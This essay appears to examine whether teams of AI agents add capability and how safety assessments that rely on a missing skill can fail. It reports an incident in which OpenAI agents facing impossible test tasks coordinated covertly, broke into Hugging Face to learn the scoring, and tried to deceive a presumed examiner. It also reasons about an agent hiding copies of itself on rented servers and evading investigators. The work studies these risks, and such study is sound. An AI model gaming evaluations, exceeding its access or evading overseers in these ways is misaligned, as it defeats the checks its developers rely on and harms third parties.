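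Kim and colleagues looked at the agents' records to see why. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third assessed a firm's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and makes the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary job.

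The fixed budget makes this waste more harmful. The average attempt used only 4,800 tokens, and centralized teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning about the task. Someone with plenty of money for computation could give the team a larger budget, but that wouldn't make a step-by-step task easier to divide.

### The 45% rule

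Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to their results, and drew from it a rule that many developers could use. Adding agents tends to help where a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt where it succeeds more often. In the equation, the number of agents has a small positive effect of 0.040, which shrinks by 0.236 for each standard deviation by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. The two cancel out at:

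0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average

That point corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true effect could be zero or negative, which would move the threshold. The 0.236 has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05, when Kim and colleagues allow for the similarity between results on the same benchmark. The p-value is 0.004 if all 260 results count as independent evidence, but they come from only six benchmarks.

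They say that their finding about diminishing returns still holds after the correction. But the corrected results show only that every system tends to do better on tasks where a single agent does better. That is unsurprising, and it isn't evidence that teams stop helping as the single agent improves.

The equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, but for three newer models it predicted a hybrid team every time, and other teams did better. Command-line tasks also fit the rule badly, since a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time and a centralized team did much worse.

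The paper's figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, estimate how much extra computation comes from failures of coordination. They do not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The rate of factual errors is a better measure of the value of checking. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. This fits the arithmetic, in which adding agents achieves little unless something catches their mistakes.

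### A team that serves customers

None of the six benchmarks involves talking to a person, which is much of what the stationery shop's agent does. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested teams in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each team had three agents running on the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted the company's policy.

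On average, the teams succeeded 28 percentage points less often than single agents, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44 points. The teams did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic checks, and about equally well in the other. The 45% rule predicted that teams would do better in two of these combinations, where a single agent succeeded about a third of the time, but they did worse by 13 and 22 points.

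About three quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team used up its budget, even though that budget was four times what a single agent needed for a fairly long conversation. Yang and Shi then removed the limit for the three combinations with the weakest single agents. The team matched the single agent in two and still lost by 10 points in the third, while using 2.6 to 5.5 times as many tokens.

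The team also did not make clearly fewer wrongful changes to the database, a kind of mistake a second opinion might have prevented. It made them in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent. It failed more often by doing nothing.

But Yang and Shi acknowledge a serious departure from the plan they registered in advance. The database agent was supposed to carry out, exactly as written, at least 90% of the orchestrator's orders to change records, but it did so for only about 25%. The orchestrator wasn't given the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes asked for tools that didn't exist or gave a tool's inputs the wrong names. Providing the descriptions raised the share to 13 of 18 orders in a short trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment. The 28-point loss is therefore partly due to bad hand-overs, and a better-designed team might lose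 much less.

The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. When an older model did, one team that had roughly tied with its single agent came out 10 points ahead, which was the study's only clear gain.

Yang and Shi also warn that chance can distort comparisons between strong and weak agents. Suppose an agent and a team both succeed 40% of the time in the long run. If the agent scores 30% in one test and 50% in another, while the team scores 40% in both, the team seems to help a weak agent and harm a strong one. To avoid this, they judged each model's strength by its scores in the other two businesses. They then couldn't tell whether stronger models gain less from teams.

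### Teams of different models

Most of these experiments used teams built from one model, whose members all have the same gaps, so they can't show whether agents fill one another's gaps. Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams, but only 13 of them, on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher.

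Only one of the 13 teams combined models from different companies. In that team, Gemini 2.5 Pro directed agents running on GPT-5, and they got 17% of the tasks right, 20 percentage points below the comparison team. The other 12 teams paired a stronger model with a weaker one from the same company, and the weaker model is unlikely to have a skill the stronger one lacks. The patchwork AGI hypothesis concerns agents with different strengths, so these results hardly test it.

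The workers' ability may matter more than the orchestrator's. With all three companies' models, mixed teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did slightly better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. The differences were only two to five points on 100 tasks, which could be chance. Even if the pattern holds for web research, it may not hold for work in which the difficult part is deciding what to ask for.

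### The message board at OpenAI

The best evidence about large groups comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

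The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, which the test's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in an internal system they all used. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

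The agents at OpenAI organised themselves. Agents on the forum MoltBook had rarely combined what they knew, but those at OpenAI had a common aim and an obvious use for one another's results. They asked questions, shared tools and divided the work into projects. During the attack, several agents acted as coordinators and assigned parts of it to others. The agents also agreed on signals for claiming a piece of shared equipment, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan.

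These arrangements often failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its request to leave them alone.

The shared records let projects outlast the agents that began them. About ten hours after the main message board started, a new agent appeared with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

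The effort could restart without records. Earlier agents had also left messages in the internal system, until heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. Within a day, new agents were leaving messages again. They could not read anything their predecessors had written, but they had similar tasks and tools, and presumably similar ideas about what to do with them.

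This continuity had limits. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Activity fell sharply, although other agents took over some of the coordination, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted some of its customs. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on July 13.

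### What the group could do that one agent could not

The group's clearest advantage was that its members could take risks for one another. An agent that wrecks its own task to see what happens can no longer use what it learns, but the rest of the group can. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to run such experiments. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way. Others arranged for the board to receive information about the scoring process that became available only after their own runs had ended, which a lone agent could not have read.

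The group could also search widely and share whatever any member found. One agent discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds stopped their other work to build on it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for some hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. The agents had an excellent verifier here, because an attempt to get into a computer system either works or fails. If each of 700 agents had even a 1% independent chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.9%.

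Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of these milestones, even if it had run for a very long time. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of it may have distracted the agents from their aims. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the large volume of material, and they warn that this analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

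Most of these advantages came from having many agents rather than from combining different skills. About 95% of the agents ran on a single unreleased model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The recruiters used strategic skills when they delegated and persuaded, but the agents they persuaded were much like them and had the same goal. A suspicious investigator would be much harder to persuade.

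The group's biggest mistake was misjudging how its answers would be checked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym led them to believe that a second check would examine how they had got those answers. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive an examiner that didn't exist. At least one agent decided that an answer produced this way would probably be accepted, but the large projects to deceive the examiner continued.

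The belief was reasonable, and the agents had no easy way to test it. The group had over a thousand members and sent 70,000 messages, but it did not correct the belief. This is the expected result of voting when the voters share their errors. A human adviser, or a model with different habits, might have asked for evidence that the second check existed.

### Ten thousand agents and a single prompt

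Mathematics offers another comparison between the number of agents and their ability. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and researchers had wondered for decades whether they can break down (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and formal verification took another 17 (Cole, 2026, *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*).

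That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent, so the team at least saved a great deal of time. It may also have found ideas that a single agent would have missed, because 10,000 agents can follow many approaches at once and abandon the ones that fail. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes the work as a loop of constructing, correcting and verifying. Mathematics suits such a loop very well because one agent can ask another to prove a precisely stated step, and a proof checker can confirm the result without any information about its purpose.

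But the agents ran on a strong model. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that the model is unreleased, that OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and that the computation cost millions of dollars. Some of the ideas may also have come from people. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge suspect that drafts they had given to OpenAI's coding tool influenced the work, but Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen the drafts. OpenAI could test what the teamwork added by giving the same model the same amount of computation and having its instances work without communicating.

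In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The results come much more from the model's strength than from an elaborate team of agents, although a single prompt can still set off a lot of computation. Even a strong model's work needs checking. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

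The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, close to the 10% in the earlier example of fifty tries. If it failed on many of the others through bad luck, repeated attempts could solve a large share of them. If it lacked the ability to solve them, more attempts would add little, and a better model would help more than a bigger team.

In neither result did a team make up for a skill the model lacked. The model was already strong at mathematics, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents built on that strength. To test whether teamwork can make up for a missing skill, researchers would have to give a similar number of agents a task the model does badly, such as predicting what a particular investigator will do next.

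### Searching together and hiding together

The large groups succeeded under conditions that the smaller experiments deliberately ruled out. Kim and colleagues gave a team no more computation than a single agent, and concluded that beyond three or four members, each agent has too little computation left for reasoning. At OpenAI, every agent on the message board had its own computation budget, and many ran for days. The mathematicians' problem and the break-in also had clear tests of success, and a failed attempt usually set the group back very little.

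An AI agent hiding copies of itself on rented servers could use a large group of agents to look for cheap computing power or weak points in a network. The group would help much less in choosing a cover story for the server provider, because the agent couldn't try several stories on the same employee, and a vote by the group would be no better than the model's understanding of people.

A larger group is also harder to hide. In Hirshleifer's terms, a search is a best-shot good because only one member needs to succeed, while secrecy is a weakest-link good because every member must avoid attention. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of giving the group away, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%, the same as the chance of finding a way in under the earlier assumption. Agents running on the same model would tend to fail in the same ways, which lowers both figures. But a large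 group can draw attention even if no member is careless. The agents' combined traffic caused the outage of July 4 and brought in OpenAI's security staff.

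## What a missing skill can prove in a safety assessment

Companies already adjust their precautions to what a model can't do. OpenAI treats its three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in improving AI itself, and fits its safeguards to that profile (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A company that relaxes a precaution because of a model's weakness has to show that the weakness prevents the harm.

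Suppose assessors find that an agent is bad at predicting investigators. They conclude that it can't keep copies of itself running secretly on rented servers for a year. This conclusion needs five premises:

1. The harm needs the skill. Here, hiding the copies requires predicting what security staff will check.
2. The model lacks the skill even when testers try hard to bring it out.
3. No tool, agent or person available to the model supplies the skill.
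4. No other route to the harm avoids the skill.
5. All of this will stay true while the model is in use.

If one premise is false, the missing skill doesn't prove that the model is harmless, though it may still be harmless for some other reason. If assessors are 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent, they can be only 59% sure that all five are true. Depending on how the premises are related, that figure can range from 50% to 90%.

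In engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also acknowledged that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Whether the harm needs the skill

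The usual objection to the first premise is that assessors mistake a helpful skill for a necessary one. To answer it, they have to specify the harm and who is trying to cause it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harm to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. AI can add missing rungs, but a novice starts with a shorter ladder than a well-equipped laboratory does.

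In a biology study that CSIS cites, for example, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed multi-stage work. The trial is some evidence that novices still need practical skill that the models didn't supply, although it could have missed a moderate effect. It provides little evidence about laboratories whose staff already have that skill.

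The fourth premise is harder to support, because nobody can list every route to a harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents given impossible hacking tasks looked for information about the scoring instead. Good evidence would come from testers who know the agent's weakness, let it use any method and score only the outcome. If the agent still fails, the result covers every route it tried, including any the testers hadn't thought of.

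With such a test, assessors may not even need to know which skill is missing. If an agent with every realistic aid repeatedly fails to stay hidden, that is evidence whatever the cause. But CSIS points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. For the worst harms, assessors have to test parts of the route and rely on argument for the rest, so they still need the premises.

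### How hard testers have to try

A poor score may reflect a poor test or too few attempts. If an agent fails all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Even a 1% success rate matters if the agent can keep trying unnoticed.

Assessors can also leave a safety margin, a gap between the measured ability and the level they consider dangerous. In 2024, METR tried to estimate how large this gap should be. Its example protocol used the margin to allow for improvements the developer might make before the next test and improvements outsiders might make, especially if they had stolen the model's weights.

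METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. In the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time. That gain of 26 percentage points, calculated from unrounded rates, was about as large as the gain from moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised success to 38%, but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

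So a margin measured from the raw model would have had to be much larger than one measured after competent training. METR cautiously concluded that a well-trained agent was hard to improve dramatically, but expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Its tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, and it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service.

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that newer agents keep improving far beyond that. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

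The token budget also changes the time horizon. AISI defined the horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's usual one. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. If assessors considered ten hours dangerous, they would see a fivefold safety margin when testing with the small budget, even though the same model would exceed the threshold with the large one.

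Margins based on older models are likely too small, because newer models gain more from extra computation. Among models released over the past year, the estimated trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of ability against computation. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

A curve that has levelled off is much better evidence that a skill is missing. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where agents can check their work, as in coding, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Feedback is poor in this way when a model has to predict what an investigator will do, so more tokens may help little. But a level curve in one scaffold doesn't rule out a gain from a better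 scaffold, or from a helper who knows the investigator.

Testing a long campaign may also require a very large number of tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a person, from millions for hour-long tasks to billions for week-long ones. It has checked this only in cybersecurity and software. If anything similar holds for strategy, a test of a months-long plan with a small token budget could end before the agent had a fair chance to succeed.

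### Testing for the abilities that make scaffolds work

Testers can't try every scaffold, and some haven't been built yet. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that careful engineering and fine-tuning can make tests of ability reliable despite this limit. He made this argument in *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post defending responsible scaling policies, under which a company stops building more capable models when tests find certain abilities and resumes only after meeting safety conditions.

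In the discussion, Hubinger conceded that he had probably put this too strongly and that testers should use the best scaffolds they have. But he didn't think the problem was very bad. He argued that scaffolds had generally added little compared with building larger models, and that chain of thought didn't help much on most tasks. Testers could also check directly whether a model had abilities that would make scaffolds work much better, such as correcting its own errors. Once a model passed a threshold for self-correction, the company could limit the model to settings where it had tested the scaffold in advance.

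METR's 2024 results fit Hubinger's first claim well, but later results are mixed. On software tasks, the advantage of the best scaffolds seems to have shrunk since late 2024, while NVIDIA's scaffold greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. His remark about chain of thought has held up worst, because developers now train models to reason at length. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger budget increased the time horizon sevenfold. That equals about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated with the small budget. Hubinger's claim still describes what rearranging prompts adds to a good coding agent, but it doesn't hold in general.

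The proposal to test for precursor abilities has held up better. A scaffold in which a model reviews its own work can't help much if the model can't detect its mistakes, so one test of error detection covers many possible scaffolds. In *Harness-Zero*, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained nothing from reviewing its own steps. For strategic work, testers could also check whether a model asks for help when it needs it, can tell good advice from bad, and revises a plan when its predictions turn out wrong.

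But a model that lacks these abilities may still benefit from outside guidance, as the same DeepSeek model did and GPT-5.4-mini did on theory-of-mind questions. A test of self-correction would have done little to predict either gain. Precursor tests are therefore more useful for raising an alarm, since a model that passes can probably exploit many aids. They are less useful for clearing a model, because one that fails may only need good instructions.

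Hubinger also thought scaffolds were much less of a problem if a company kept its strongest model in-house instead of releasing it widely. Keeping the model in-house limits what outsiders can build around it, but agents can still combine by themselves, as OpenAI's did during an internal test in July.

In his post, he also expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so that measuring any of them should be enough. He added that companies could test this and change course if it proved wrong. But even if two skills are highly correlated across models because both improve with every generation, one can reach a dangerous level years before the other. Assessors could infer the second skill from the first only if they knew the size of the gap and had reason to think it was stable. GPT-5.6 has high capability in some risk areas but not in self-improvement, which is a reason to measure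 dangerous abilities separately.

### Testing the model or testing the system

Most safety rules for advanced AI are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, dispute that assumption in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They distinguish three sources of capability gains: more computation while a model is running; scaffolds, tools and specialised training; and restricted assets such as classified data.

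Scaffolds and restricted assets can each undermine a test that a developer runs before release. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many of its own attempts. They also cite Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Scaffolds are cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy a good one once it is published. Restricted assets are even harder to assess because the developer can't obtain them for testing.

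This makes the third premise, that nothing available supplies the missing skill, very hard to prove in general. Goemans and colleagues suggest replacing the search for a model's absolute limit with a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" For the agent on rented servers, assessors might allow one month, $5,000, other companies' models and a few freelancers. If the agent still couldn't predict the security team's actions, the assessors would have direct evidence that the premise holds for an agent with those resources.

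Most impressive systems run on models at or near the frontier, so the model may still limit what its aids can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that model tests remain important, but argue that cheap aids let more people reach a given level of danger even if the highest level stays the same. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens. It recommends watching public benchmarks and software sites after a model's release for new ways to boost it, and testing the model again when one appears.

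Testing one system at a time can also miss what a network of systems does. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for "collective capability signatures". The main sign would be a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking. Overseers would also track the hardest tasks the best groups complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents exchange a great deal of information. Because general ability may emerge gradually, Tomašev and colleagues suggest following trends as well as setting thresholds.

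To apply this, overseers would need to see messages between agents that may belong to different companies. They would also need to give one agent the same task and as much computation as the whole group, or they might mistake the effect of extra computation for a new collective skill. By the time a network routinely solves such tasks, it already has the ability, so this kind of monitoring can show that an earlier assessment was wrong but can't replace one.

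### When a scaffold changes conduct

Assessments rely on what models refuse to do as well as on what they can't do. Hubinger's post separates tests of whether a model could do something if it tried from tests of whether it would try. Scaffolds can affect both what a model is able to do and what it will try to do.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions about social bias, common misconceptions, flattering a user's opinions, and which requests to refuse. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: the simple ReAct loop, a team in which a second instance criticised the answer, and "map-reduce". In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers. Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when models answered directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. Map-reduce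 produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than direct answering did.

These averages hide large differences between models:

| | Safe answers, no scaffold | ReAct | With a critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
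| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without the flattery questions | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

On the flattery questions alone, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama's by 18.8, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Much of the drop in map-reduce came from the test, not from a change in the models' values. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually left the answer options out of the separate calls. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama recovered none.

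Lost answer options can't explain every change, however. In map-reduce, Llama's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, and those requests had no answer options. The rate possibly fell because part of a harmful request can look harmless by itself, although Gringras didn't isolate the cause.

The wording of a scaffold's prompts also affects accuracy. In another experiment, models reviewed their answers to the bias questions in the same number of steps, but the instructions varied in strictness. The strictest instructions lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, and models more often said that a passage didn't contain the answer when it did. An instruction meant to make a system safer can therefore make it less useful without making it more careful about real dangers.

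The questions were short, and the scaffolds had no outside search or other external tools. The study didn't test whether agents deceive people or seek power, so it can't show how scaffolds affect those tendencies. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Opus's results were excluded. An assessment that relies on a model refusing should test those refusals in the scaffold that people will use.

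### How long an assessment lasts

The fifth premise can fail even if nobody changes the model. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 assessment on July 9, 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra had them. An agent running on GPT-5.6 could now gain a far more skilled helper if it got access to Astra, even though GPT-5.6 itself had not become a better hacker.

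Lower prices can have a similar effect, because they let people afford budgets that testers considered unrealistic. If models start learning from experience by changing their weights, a test before release will cover only their starting point. Goemans and colleagues warn that such a model could drift into unsafe behaviour by accident or because someone feeds it harmful data.

Assessors could support the premise by setting an expiry date and listing events that require a new test, such as the release of a stronger model that the agent could call or a scaffold that fills the gap. METR's warning that its May judgement might not hold for long served a similar purpose. A margin can also help estimate the expiry date. If the horizons of available models double every 3.6 months, a fourfold margin will be gone in about seven months.

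Current safety frameworks recognise part of the problem. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2025 rules, which treat "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise describes the critical level as what a model can do "with the right tools and access". By this standard, a low score for the bare model isn't enough to clear it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising the framework in August.

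The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation to "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Examples include scaffolding, tools and the amount of computation. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it is not aimed at a company that builds a stronger system around someone else's model. The clause also doesn't clearly cover an agent that recruits its own helpers against its developer's wishes, since the agent is neither a person misusing the model nor part of the expected use.
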